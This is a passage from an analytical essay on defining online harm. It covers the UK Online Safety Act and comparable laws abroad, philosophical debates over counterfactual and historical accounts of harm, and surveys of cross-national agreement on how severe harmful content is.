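In July 2022 nine senior Conservatives wrote to the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, asking her to remove the rules on legal but harmful content. They warned that a future government, including a Labour one, could use the bill to restrict free speech, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *UK government scraps controversial proposals to tackle legal but harmful content*. In November 2022 Dorries's successor, Michelle Donelan, removed the duties that applied to adults. The UK government's press release, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, explains that the duties would have given companies an incentive to take down too much and given future governments influence over what companies did about legal speech.

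Donelan also dropped a proposed crime of sending a message meant to cause at least "serious distress" without a reasonable excuse, because critics feared it would punish people for causing offence. She kept the duties towards children.

For adults, the government offered a "triple shield". Companies would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service, and give users tools to avoid certain legal material, such as posts that glorify eating disorders. Rex, who was recovering from binge-eating, could use tools like these to avoid pictures of meals without a minister having to decide whether the pictures are harmful.

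In one respect the episode supports letting lawmakers decide. They drew a line, people objected, and they moved it and gave their reasons. But the change left companies to decide which legal posts adults may see, and voters have no say over who writes Instagram's rules, though they can help to remove a culture secretary. Companies remained free to set any terms they liked, and the state would now make them enforce those terms. In *Changes to Online Safety Bill embed power of tech companies*, the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, called the replacement "equally worrying".

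The government backed the changes with an Ipsos poll of 1,032 people aged 16 to 75, in which 83% thought social media companies should have a duty to protect children who use their platforms and 4% disagreed. The results in the press release don't cover what children need protecting from, so they don't show whether the public agrees on that.

### What Parliament passed

Under section 234 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, harm means "physical or psychological harm". Parliament did not define "psychological", but it specified that harm can build up when someone repeatedly sees similar content, including content supplied by an algorithm. It also included indirect harm, as when content leads a person to injure themselves or mistreat somebody else. The rule on repetition matches what Ofcom's interviewees had described the year before.

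For children, Parliament combined two lists with a general test. Section 61 of the Act lists the kinds of legal content that children most need protection from: pornography, and material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Section 62 lists further kinds. Under section 60, content on neither list still counts if there is a material risk that it will do "significant harm" to "an appreciable number" of British children. A risk that comes from the content's potential financial impact does not count under this test.

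If the dieting videos encourage behaviour associated with an eating disorder, they are on the first list and a regulator doesn't have to prove their effects. If they are ordinary recipes for losing weight, a regulator would have to use the general test, and could point to the three months of repetition. Under either rule the girl's own depression score, her missed meals and her opinion of the videos are irrelevant, because the law is concerned with risk to children in general. This makes the rule far easier to apply than the rules for a damages claim. But a video that gravely harms a handful of children in unusual circumstances may fall outside the general test, since Parliament gave no figure for "an appreciable number" and a handful may not be enough.

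The same Act uses a different standard of harm for the communications offences in Part 10, where the definition in section 234 does not apply. Under section 179, a person commits an offence if they send a message they know to be false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm", and have no reasonable excuse, whether or not the message harms anybody. "Non-trivial" is a lower bar than "significant", even though this offence can lead to prison. The requirements that the sender know the message is false and intend harm make up for the lower bar.

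### Definitions elsewhere

New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015* defines harm as "serious emotional distress", an effect that Britain's legislators eventually left out of their own law. Community Law's public guide, *Criminal offences under the Harmful Digital Communications Act*, explains that a court can convict only if the sender intended harm, the victim suffered it, and an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position would have suffered it too. According to the guide, judges may consider how extreme the language was, whether the sender repeated it, how many people saw it, and the victim's age and other characteristics. They may also consider whether the statement was true, so a true statement can still be criminal. An individual faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to $50,000.

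Legislators had settled that serious emotional distress was the relevant harm, but judges still had to decide how much distress counted as serious. David Harvey's *Case Note* recounts the first case in which a judge examined the offence. In November 2016 a District Court judge dismissed the charge, ruling that the defendant had no case to answer. The police appealed, arguing that the judge had set the threshold for serious emotional distress in the wrong place, and the High Court allowed the appeal.

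Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021, in protecting adults from online abuse, counts serious distress as serious harm to mental health, but not ordinary emotional reactions such as grief, fear or anger. Lord Oliver left grief out of English negligence law for much the same reason. In 2024 the Australian government proposed a much broader definition in a misinformation bill, where serious harm included harm to elections, public health and confidence in the banks. It withdrew the bill that November because it lacked the votes in the Senate.

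Canada's government introduced an online harms bill the same year. The bill listed seven kinds of harmful content, including intimate images shared without consent and content that foments hatred, rather than defining harm in general. Content would not count as fomenting hatred just because it humiliated or offended people. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

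The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has no general definition of harm either. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. These risks include illegal content and negative effects on civic debate, elections, public health and the protection of minors.

| Law or bill | What counts | Threshold | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
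| UK draft bill, 2021, legal content seen by adults | Physical or psychological impact | Significant and adverse for an adult of ordinary sensibilities | Reasonable grounds to believe there was a material risk |
| UK Act, 2023, children | Listed content, or physical or psychological harm | For unlisted content, significant harm to an appreciable number of children | That the content is on a list, or a material risk |
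| UK Act, 2023, false messages | Psychological or physical harm | Non-trivial | That the sender knew the message was false, meant to harm and had no reasonable excuse |
| New Zealand, 2015, criminal offence | Emotional distress | Serious | Intention, actual harm, and likely harm to an ordinary person in the victim's position |
| Australia, 2021, abuse of adults | Harm to body or mental health | Serious, beyond ordinary emotional reactions | That an ordinary person would think the sender probably intended it, and would find the post menacing, harassing or offensive in the target's position |
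| Australia, 2024, misinformation (withdrawn) | Harm to elections, public health, the economy and other listed interests | Serious | That the content was verifiably false or misleading and reasonably likely to contribute to the harm |
| Canada, 2024 (lapsed) | Seven listed kinds of content | Set separately for each kind | That the content is of a listed kind |
| EU, 2022, largest platforms | Listed risks, including to civic debate and public health | Actual or foreseeable negative effects | Platforms must assess the risks themselves |

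Suppose the false rumour in the group chat badly upsets the pupil it names for a week but does not make her ill. In New Zealand the sender may have committed a crime if he meant to upset her and an ordinary girl in her position would also have been badly upset. In Britain he may have committed one even if the rumour did not upset her, provided he knew it was false and meant to harm her. European regulators would not look at her case under the rules on systemic risk, but they might want to know how often such rumours spread on the platform and what the company was doing about them.

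In *How do we understand online harms?* (2024), Benjamin Farrand argues that the British and European laws rest on different ideas of harm. In his account, British law covers physical and psychological harm to individuals from specific illegal activities. EU law also covers harm to society, which it attributes to systems instead of individual behaviour. Farrand expects this difference to make it harder for the two sides to cooperate and share expertise. Bristows' *Comparing the UK and EU online safety regimes* (2025), a law firm's guide, draws a similar contrast between protecting users, especially children, and managing systemic risk.

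Farrand's description fits the British rules for adults better than the rules for children, which cover plenty of legal content and take account of what algorithms do. The British and European laws differ more clearly over who can suffer harm. If months of false posts led people to distrust an election count without making anyone ill, the European law would cover the effect, but the British definition would not unless the posts were illegal for some other reason. Britain considered something closer to the European position in 2019, when its ministers talked about trust and a way of life, so the gap partly results from choices politicians made over the next four years.

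A legislature could choose a wider definition than either. According to an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, a "social harm" approach would include harm from inequality and from the imbalance of power between platforms and their users. Content would then be only one of the ways platforms do harm.

### Majorities and unpopular speakers

Elected lawmakers answer to majorities, and a majority may be tempted to find harm in whatever a minority does. The Open Rights Group raised this worry early. Its *ORG Regulation Report II* (2020) warned that ministers planned to give a regulator "a broad duty to decide if a risk of harm exists" and wanted platforms to remove legal material that the ministers considered morally offensive.

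American history supports this worry. Harcourt describes how, in the 1990s, a member of the armed forces with HIV could be convicted of assault for having unprotected sex with an unmarried colleague, even if the colleague knew about the infection and consented. Government lawyers argued that the state had a compelling interest in the complete celibacy of these service members. AIDS was a terrible danger, but a majority can still treat a minority badly by choosing which real harms to punish and how severely.

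One protection is that politicians expect to lose power eventually. The nine Conservatives opposed their own government's bill partly because they could imagine Labour using it. This expectation restrains parties that take turns in office, but it does little to protect a religious group with one per cent of the vote, because such a group will never be in a position to use the law against anyone.

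Courts can protect such a group, but their power varies by country. American judges can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution. British judges can only declare an Act incompatible with human rights, which leaves it in force until Parliament changes it. Political pressure, not a court ruling, led to the removal of the British duty for adults.

The wording of a definition can also protect minorities. Suppose a couple from a hated religious minority post their wedding video and it upsets the town. They would not be guilty under New Zealand's criminal law, because they didn't post it to hurt anyone. Britain's offence of false communication would not apply either, because the wedding took place. Rules for platforms offer less reassurance, because they usually concern a post's likely effect rather than the poster's motive. If the wedding seriously upset enough children in the town,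 a hostile regulator might try to argue that the video met the general test in section 60. The main obstacle would be the threshold of significant harm.

Setting the threshold by the number of people harmed creates the opposite danger, that lawmakers overlook harm to a small group. Mockery that seriously hurts deaf children might reach too few of them to count as an appreciable number. Parliament could avoid this by adding the group to its list, but such a small group is also likely to have trouble getting lawmakers' attention.

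If lawmakers don't decide what counts as harm, someone else will. In Britain, companies now decide this for most legal posts that adults see. A minority that fears a hostile Parliament also has reason to fear companies' terms of service, since a company that wants to please advertisers and most of its users may adopt much the same idea of harm as the majority.

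## Can harm be defined without a value judgement?

A minority group that fears both Parliament and the platforms would be safer if harm had a neutral definition that friendly and hostile officials had to apply in the same way. The best candidate in recent philosophy is that an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. A bus harms the pedestrian it hits because he would have walked home if it had missed.

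### Worse off than otherwise

Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, gives a formal version. An event *e* is harmful overall for a person *S* if and only if *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. A possible world is a way that everything might have gone, and the closest one is the one most like ours in which the event is missing. If W stands for how well S's life goes, the size of the harm is a subtraction:

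harm to S = W(without e) − W(with e)

A positive result is a harm and a negative one is a benefit.

Suppose the girl who watched the dieting videos has a well-being score of 60 out of 100 after the three months. If her score would have been 68 without the videos, they harmed her by 8 points. If exams would have brought her down to 60 anyway, the videos did her no harm overall. If she would have been lonelier without them and scored 55, they did her good. If we don't know which figure is right, we lack evidence, but we don't yet disagree about values.

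The formula leaves out wrongdoing, rights and diagnosis, so it can apply to earthquakes as well as insults. It also avoids a weakness of defining harm by comparing people with their own past. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, describes a man whose pain is about to stop when somebody makes it continue. That person plainly harms him, though he is never in more pain than before.

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley agrees that this is the most promising definition available. He sees one of its attractions as being that people with different ideas of a good life can all use it. But he thinks two problems are fatal to it.

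### The golf clubs

Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have enjoyed them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If an event harms people whenever they would have been better off without it, then Batman's change of mind harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because failing to benefit people is not the same as harming them. Philosophers call this objection the omission problem.

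Hanna accepts that if the Joker harmed Robin by keeping him from getting the golf clubs, then Batman's change of mind harmed Robin too, since the Joker's talk affected Robin only by changing Batman's mind. Hanna thinks this harm is just very small, but denies that the definition makes every missed kindness a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. It may be that, had he not made that decision, he would never have had the idea, and Robin would not have got the car either. Readers who think the golf clubs are too trivial to matter can add that a harm must leave someone worse off by at least a certain amount.

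De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues against the defence that only events can harm. On that view, a man who never thinks of helping anyone cannot harm people by not helping, while a kinder man who considers helping and decides not to may harm them. The Joker is also irrelevant to the example. Without him, Batman buys a present and then keeps it, which is the kind of case Bradley had in mind.

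De Villiers-Botha thinks people hesitate to call this harm because they assume that Robin is doing well. If he were clinically depressed, his psychiatrist had suggested golf and he could not afford clubs, it would be much easier to believe that Batman harms him. Robin is worse off without the clubs in both versions, but he needs them only in the second.

The same problem arises online. Suppose a company builds a setting that would show girls under sixteen fewer dieting videos, schedules its launch and then shelves it. Under the definition, shelving it harmed a girl if the launch would otherwise have gone ahead and helped her. A rival company that never thought of such a setting made no decision that could count as harm. A regulator who relied on the definition alone would therefore be harsher on the company that had tried to help.

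### Two causes of the same loss

Bradley also raises the problem of pre-emption, in which one event causes a loss that another was about to cause. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He is no worse off than he would have been without the heart attack, so under the definition the heart attack did not harm him.

Hanna replies by separating overall harm from harm in some respect. Surgery that saves a patient's life harms her in one respect, because the surgeon cuts her open, but benefits her overall. The heart attack likewise harms Batman in some respects, because it hurts and because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future. De Villiers-Botha objects that the surgeon's cut is necessary to save the patient, whereas the heart attack and the cannonball merely happen to coincide, and Batman still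 dies.

Bradley also uses a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which Bobby Knight, angry at a philosopher called Phil, chokes him. If Knight had not learned some self-control in anger management classes, he would have dismembered Phil instead. Under the definition, the choking was good for Phil. Bradley points out that on this reasoning people could make their violence beneficial to their victims just by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise have done worse.

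For free acts like Knight's, Hanna therefore changes the comparison to the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act of that type, and the type depends on the agent's most basic intention. Knight's most basic intention was to hurt Phil, so we should compare the choked Phil with a Phil whom nobody attacked. De Villiers-Botha replies that this brings blame into a definition that was supposed to come before any question of blame. It also doesn't cover accidents. If a philosopher trips over a book, crushes her windpipe and so avoids a runaway lawnmower, there is no intention to determine the comparison, but most people would still say that the fall harmed her.

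Pre-emption matters a great deal for social media because users can easily switch apps. If the girl would have watched the same dieting videos on another app, the app she did use made her no worse off overall. If she had used the other app instead, its lawyers could have given the same defence. The two companies might cause a great many girls to lose their appetite, yet neither would count as having harmed anyone. Hanna's idea of a group of events, which comes from the philosopher Neil Feit, lets a regulator consider the two apps together.

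Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, finds the same structure in an American case of 1927. Two separate fires joined and burned down a house. Either would have destroyed it alone, so neither fire left the owner worse off than he would have been without it. Perry concludes that harm is better understood historically, as causing someone to be worse off than before. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a similar view. On that view the fires were harmful, and so were the dieting videos if they really were a cause of the girl's decline. But the view has difficulty with Holtug's man in pain, and with the boy in an earlier example whose depression lifted more slowly because of the bleak videos he watched.

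### What the formula leaves open

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern tried to settle such cases with mathematics, partly because self-driving cars have no informal sense of harm to guide them. Their definition adds a utility function, *u*, which gives every outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility, *d*, against which to judge what happened. Roughly, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome whose utility is below the default, and if some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

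If the girl's outcome has a utility of 0.70 and would have had a utility of 0.78 without the videos, whether the videos harmed her depends on the default. They harmed her if the default is 0.75, but not if it is 0.65 because we expect fifteen-year-olds to have difficult periods, even though the videos left her worse off. No further measurement of the girl could show which default is right. The three authors accept this and write that to call something harm "we will have to justify both these choices". They consider it an advantage that a disagreement over whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain becomes a disagreement over the default.

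Value judgements enter the definition of harm at four points. The most basic is the choice of utilities, meaning which states count as worse. Holtug considers three families of theory about well-being. If well-being is pleasure, the girl's enjoyment of the videos counts in their favour and her low mood counts against them. If it is getting what one wants, she is doing well, unless she also wants her friends back. If some things are good for people whatever they feel, friendship and regular meals may be among them, and she has lost some of both. Observers who hold different theories could agree on every fact about her life, with and without the videos, and still disagree about whether she is worse off.

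For this reason de Villiers-Botha calls the neutrality of the counterfactual account illusory. The account appears to work in ordinary cases because people tacitly share a view of well-being. Bradley treats claims about what is bad in itself as claims about well-being, not harm. That separation is reasonable for philosophers, but a regulator who has to decide whether the videos harmed the girl needs an answer to both questions. Perry, who rejects the counterfactual account, also holds that working out what counts as an adverse effect on somebody's interests "clearly involves substantive moral argument".

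### Choosing a baseline

Choosing a baseline often involves another value judgement. In the table, a higher depression score is worse. The girl's score of 9 after three months comes from the original example, and the other figures are invented.

| Baseline | Score on that baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her own score before the videos | 6 | Worse by 3 |
| An average girl in her year, during exams | 10 | Better by 1 |
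| The same three months without the videos | 8 | Worse by 1 |
| The same three months, with the videos on another app | 9 | No difference |
| The same three months, with a filter that the company ought to have provided | 7 | Worse by 2 |

Some of these baselines are poor for reasons that have little to do with politics. Holtug points out that if the baseline were what is normal for human beings, people could take a great deal from an unusually happy person without harming her. Other baselines are openly moral. Perry discusses an example from Feinberg in which a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. She counts as having harmed him only if we compare his condition with what it would have been had she done her duty. The last row of the table also relies on a duty, because it depends on what platforms owe to fifteen-year-old girls.

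The choice of baseline can determine whether an act counts as harm, even when someone's life is at stake. In Cohen's example, Sue is drowning, and a man in a boat could save her but turns away. If the baseline is the normal condition of people, who are mostly on dry land, he sets back her interests. Cohen thinks the baseline should be Sue's condition when the man found her, so that he wrongs her terribly but does not harm her. Cohen acknowledges that many people disagree.

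### How bad, and with whose agreement

Deciding how severe a harm must be also requires a value judgement. Holtug asks why the state should be allowed to use force to prevent a loss of 100 units of well-being but not a loss of 99. Holtug's best answer is a sliding scale, on which it takes a more serious harm to justify a prison sentence than a small fine. Three points on the girl's questionnaire might then justify making a company offer a filter, but not banning the videos.

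A sliding scale still leaves the problem of adding up small harms. If one person's pain is just bad enough to justify coercion, it would be odd to say that the state could protect that person but not 100 people each in very slightly less pain. By the same reasoning, the state could protect 200 people in slightly less pain again, and so on, until a huge number of mildly upset people carry as much weight as the one in pain. Holtug concludes that the harm principle, read this way, would not rule out a ban on Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, which upset many Muslims. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, has questioned whether such comparisons can be chained together. A video that slightly lowers the mood of ten million teenagers raises the same difficulty, and measuring their mood more precisely will not solve it.

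Finally, people disagree about whether consent and wrongdoing affect what counts as harm. Bradley and Hanna think they don't, because a falling boulder injures someone in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. In their view, the push matters only to blame. Perry likewise thinks that a person can harm another without being at fault. Cohen follows Feinberg in counting only wrongful setbacks as harms, and compares two cases. Nancy empties Bill's wallet, while Jill takes from Frank's wallet the money he owes her, as they had agreed. Both men end up with less cash, but for Cohen only Bill is harmed.

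A fifteen-year-old girl has watched dieting videos for three months. Nobody forced her to, and she says she likes them. If consent can prevent something from being harm, we have to decide whether her consent counts, and whether tapping on one video is agreement to three months of them. Leaving consent out makes the definition simpler but only moves the value judgement to a later stage. A regulator who counts every repaid debt as harm to the debtor must still explain why the law should not interfere with repayment, and the explanation would be that the debtor agreed to it.

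### A punch in the ring

Calling a physical injury bad is a value judgement, even when the injury is visible on an X-ray. Suppose one boxer breaks another's nose. The X-ray shows that the bone is in two pieces, but not that this is bad. People sometimes pay for damage to their bodies, as when a dentist pulls a tooth or a jeweller pierces an ear. But the boxer is worse off on all three of Holtug's theories, because the broken nose hurts, he did not want it and it makes breathing harder.

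The baseline is just as easy to set. The nose was straight before the punch and would have stayed straight without it. Even if the next punch in the combination would have broken it half a second later, as in the example of Batman's cannonball, hardly anyone at the ringside would accept that the first punch did no harm. On severity, people may argue about cases between a trivial red cheek and bleeding in the brain, such as a mild concussion with no lasting symptoms, but few would call a broken nose too minor to count as harm.

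People disagree about whether consent makes a difference to harm. The same punch thrown in a car park would wrongfully set back the man's interests, so on Cohen's account it would harm him. In the ring, between adults who accepted the risk and kept to the rules, it resembles Jill taking the money that Frank owed her. The punch hurts the boxer, in Cohen's sense, but does not harm him. As Bradley and Hanna use the word, the two punches are equally harmful, though only the one in the car park is an assault. A punch thrown after the bell is harder to classify, and so is the brain damage that a career of such fights may cause.

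Calling a broken nose a harm therefore requires the same judgements as calling a spell of low mood a harm. Most people don't notice themselves making these judgements about a broken nose, because different ideas of a good life and different baselines lead to the same answer. A narrow, physical definition of harm causes fewer arguments, but it still depends on values.

### Giving up on the word

Holtug finds that the harm principle is implausible whether harm is defined by well-being, by amounts or kinds of well-being, or with moral conditions built in. Holtug tests each definition by whether the resulting principle would protect roughly the freedoms that liberals have used it to defend, such as gay sex between consenting adults. Definitions that count distress as harm fail because some people are distressed by what others do in private.

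Holtug himself, though, considers much of this evidence less damaging. Forbidding a law that we plainly need is a worse fault in the harm principle than failing to forbid a bad one, because other principles can rule out the bad law. A defender can say that Rushdie's novel did upset people and that freedom of expression protects it anyway. The harm principle then protects liberty less than Mill's admirers hoped. When the principle and a definition of harm together give a bad result, the fault may also lie with the definition, which is consistent with Folland's (2022) defence of the principle.

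Bradley goes further than Holtug and wants moral theory to stop using the concept of harm, which Bradley calls "a Frankensteinian jumble". A law could partly follow this advice by naming specific effects, such as self-injury and eating disorders, instead of banning harmful content. The British Parliament partly did this when it listed kinds of content. Naming the effects would make it much clearer what a company had to prevent, but somebody would still have to explain why eating disorders are on the list and boredom is not, and the explanation would sound much like a claim about harm. De Villiers-Botha would keep the concept too, because so much ordinary moral thinking depends on it, but doubts that any good definition can avoid taking a position on well-being.

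The counterfactual account also has defenders. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that context helps to fix the comparison, as it does for other statements about what would have happened. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and causation*, defends a version in which harm is always relative to an alternative. On this view, choking a man harms him compared with leaving him alone but not compared with dismembering him, and there is no further fact about whether the choking harms him apart from such comparisons. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, instead propose replacing the account with one based on an event's negative influence on well-being.

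Any of these philosophers could be right about what harm is, but someone still has to choose the contrast, and "negative influence on well-being" still requires a view of well-being. The company would like to contrast its videos with the same videos on another app, and the girl's mother would like to contrast them with no videos at all. Northcott's version usefully makes it obvious that they are answering different questions, but it does not show which question a court should ask.

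The philosopher John Horton objected that there is no uncontroversial way to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Cohen answers that particular cases can be uncontroversial even if no general category is. Killing is usually a harm, but if Joe killed Nancy because she was trying to kill him, we think differently about it. We assess a new case by asking which clear cases it resembles, much as judges do with precedents. Cohen welcomes the remaining uncertainty because it forces people to reason morally before they interfere.

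For dieting videos, a clear case of harm might be a chat group whose leaders coach girls in eating disorders, and a clearly harmless case might be a cookery programme with a recipe for salad. Three months of "what I eat in a day" videos lie between them. Comparing the cases helps by directing attention to particular features, such as whether the videos praise hunger and whether the software kept sending more of them. It works less well if people disagree about the clear cases or about which similarities matter.

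### Findings still depend on the facts

Claims about harm can be right or wrong even if the definition of harm rests on a value judgement. Where to set a poverty line, for example, depends partly on what people think a decent life requires. Once the line is set, whether a household's income falls below it does not depend on anyone's values.

The same is true for the girl. Suppose a regulator decides that a higher depression score is worse, that her score should be compared with what it would have been over the same three months without the videos, that a rise of three points is enough to count as harm, and that a fifteen-year-old's consent makes no difference. Whether the videos harmed her is then a question of fact, though the answer may be very hard to discover, and a company that says her score would have gone up anyway needs evidence about girls like her. Mixed claims such as "dieting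 videos harm well-being" combine decisions like the regulator's with a question of fact.

People can also test how much the value judgements matter by changing them. If the girl had starved herself until she needed hospital treatment, every baseline except the other app would show a large loss, every plausible threshold would be met, and almost nobody would conclude that she was unharmed because she liked the videos. With a score of 9, one baseline shows a loss of three points and another a gain of one. A regulator who says that the videos harmed her should be able to say which baseline this depends on and why a fifteen-year-old is entitled to it.

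## Do people agree less about harm as effects become less tangible?

Almost everyone calls a broken nose a harm, whatever their idea of a good life. Such cases might suggest a general rule that the less tangible an effect is, the less people agree that it is a harm. If this rule holds, legislators can avoid most disputes by dealing only with injuries and financial losses, and they should expect more disagreement when they turn to distress, reputation or public trust.

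The rule concerns what people think, so researchers can test it by asking them, but the results depend heavily on the question. Suppose two parents hear about the false rumour in the group chat. They may disagree about whether losing friends for a term is a harm. They may agree that it is, but disagree about whether it is worse than a broken wrist. They may agree on both points and still disagree about whether the platform should delete the chat. Researchers who study online content have mostly asked what platforms should do, so it is easy to mistake disagreement about deletion for disagreement about harm.

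### Sixty-six kinds of content in eight countries

Jiang and colleagues compared judgements of severity by surveying 1,696 adults who had used Facebook in the past 30 days, roughly 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The researchers took 66 kinds of harmful content from platforms' rules and asked each person to judge a random 33. For each kind, the person read a short case, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects, then said how much they would fine whoever posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. Zero meant that the content was not harmful, and there was no upper limit.

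Some answers were wild, including a fine of 10^17 dollars. The researchers capped the top 5% of figures, converted each person's answers to a common scale and averaged the two questions to get a severity score. In every country the scores rose roughly exponentially from the mildest item to the worst, along a curve of this form:

severity = A × e^(kx)

Here x is an item's rank, counting up from the mildest, A sets the starting level and k sets how fast the curve climbs. Americans scored child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as high as "engagement abuse", which mostly means clickbait. When asked how upsetting each item was on a five-point scale, they gave the same two items 4.68 and 2.48, but people can't use a five-point scale to say that one thing is vastly worse than another.

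No two countries ranked the items in the same order. Correlations between pairs of countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The researchers conclude that there was much more disagreement than agreement, but these correlations suggest more agreement than that.

The researchers also sorted the items into nine topics and found each topic's median rank. Rank 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

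| Topic | Whole sample | Country that ranked it most severe | Country that ranked it least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups, such as child abuse | 10 | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 |
| Financial harm, such as fraud and privacy violations | 15.5 | Vietnam, 15 | Egypt, 22 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 23 | Egypt, 15 | Turkey, 42 |
| Self-harm, including eating disorders | 28.5 | Indonesia, 23.5 | Vietnam, 40.5 |
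| Violence, such as pictures of mutilated people | 31 | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 |
| Regulated goods, such as marijuana | 31.5 | Vietnam, 23 | Egypt, 48.5 |
| Sexual content | 36 | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 |
| Other harm to particular targets, such as theft | 43 | Vietnam, 32 | United States, 46.5 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | Indonesia and Vietnam, 56.5 | Egypt and Turkey, 61.5 |

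Financial harm ranked above self-harm and violence in all eight countries. This doesn't mean people care more about money than about physical injury, because the violent content listed was mostly images and half of each severity score came from the fine respondents chose. Someone who thinks a girl who posts photographs of her own cuts needs help may not want to fine her, which lowers the severity score for self-harm.

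Countries agreed most about the items at the top and bottom of the list and least about those in the middle. Clickbait came last or second to last everywhere. The sale of marijuana had the widest spread of ranks. The highest and lowest country rankings were 45 places apart for depictions of self-injury, and also for content that sexualises minors.

Part of that pattern follows from averaging ranks. If eight countries give an item an average rank of 2, their ranks add up to 16, so no country can have placed it lower than 9th. An item with an average rank of 33 could come first in one country and last in another. Items near either end of the list therefore can't vary much. But the agreement on child exploitation at one end and clickbait at the other is real, because if the countries had ranked everything at random, nearly every item would have averaged somewhere near the middle. Chance probably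 exaggerates the disagreement in between, because each item had only about 100 ratings per country and a gap of 45 places is the difference between the two most distant countries out of eight.

The items on which countries disagreed most do not look especially intangible. Eighteen kinds of content differed in rank by at least 33 places between countries, including gun sales, animal abuse, voter fraud, sexually explicit language and the promotion of eating disorders. Countries agreed most about clickbait, although its effects, a little wasted time and mild irritation, are among the least tangible on the list. Financial harm fits better with the idea that people agree more about tangible effects, since its median rank varied by only seven places between countries. The survey provides little evidence either way about bodily harm, because respondents judged posts and online conduct, not injuries.

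National averages can also hide disagreement within a country. The common scale ran from 0 to 550,000, and each person's highest figure was set to 550,000. Child exploitation imagery averaged about 259,000 in the United States, which suggests that many Americans gave their highest figure to something else.

### Crimes, illnesses and the word "bodily"

Legal scholars who study opinions about crime report more agreement. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban conclude that people of different backgrounds and cultures share judgements about physical aggression, taking property without consent and deception in transactions. Robinson adds in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal* that people agree on which of two crimes is more blameworthy, but not on the exact sentence for either. Two studies tried to find where agreement on ranking ends, but could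 not.

The crimes in this core have bodily or financial effects, so the work seems to support the claim. Critics object that the researchers' choice of cases leaves out what cultures argue about, such as whether a particular killing counts as murder. When a householder shoots a burglar dead, the effect is tangible and people still disagree about whether the shooting was a crime, but hardly anyone would deny that the death was a harm.

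Doctors and economists have collected a different sort of judgement, about how bad it is to live with a given illness. They express it as a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a 2019 survey of 37,318 people in Japan about 231 conditions. The weights ran from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. They correlated highly with an earlier set of global weights, but for 55 of the 226 conditions in both sets, the two weights differed by more than a factor of two. A similar European paper, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, cites an earlier comparison of 14 countries that found significant differences in how people ranked health states.

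People disagree about severity even when the effect is a medical condition. They broadly agree on how to rank conditions, but not on how much worse one is than another, and a harm threshold depends on that difference. For example, two people can both rank a sprained ankle as less severe than a broken leg and disagree about whether the ankle is bad enough for a lawsuit.

The claim also assumes that people can sort effects into tangible and intangible ones. Francis Shen tested something close to this in *Mind, Body, and the Criminal Law*, because American assault laws punish "bodily" injury but mostly don't explain what it is. People eligible for jury service were often confused and disagreed about which injuries were bodily, and their answers shifted significantly with the definition they received. Shen also concluded that evidence from brain science would probably lead jurors to count as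 bodily some injuries traditionally thought of as non-physical, unless a judge told them otherwise.

A brain scan can thus make distress look more tangible without making it worse. In *Emotional Harm as "Bodily Injury" in the Law*, Shen (2015) argues, much as Brison did about speech, that the division between physical and emotional pain is scientifically unsound. Shen adds that there may still be good legal reasons to treat kinds of pain differently, and is unsure whether assault should include causing emotional pain. In *Sentencing Enhancement and the Crime Victim's Brain*, Shen (2014) holds that whether a mental injury is bad enough for a harsher sentence is a legal question, not a scientific one.

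These surveys show disagreement about the word "bodily", which is not the same as disagreement about harm. A juror could think post-traumatic stress is worse than a broken arm and still say it is not a bodily injury.

### A hateful post in ten countries

Hate speech is a useful test because many of its effects, such as fear and lost standing, are intangible. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries for *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*. They adapted an example from X's rules into a post that called for punishment and described its targets as "filthy animals". The researchers randomly assigned each person to read that the post attacked someone for their ethnic group or skin colour, their gender or their sexual orientation.

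Across the sample, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. Only 6.9% wanted it to do nothing, and the others preferred a warning label or a smaller audience. Support for removal or suspension varied little with the target, from 69.2% when the post attacked someone's gender to 74.2% when it attacked their ethnic group. It varied more by country, ranging from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France.

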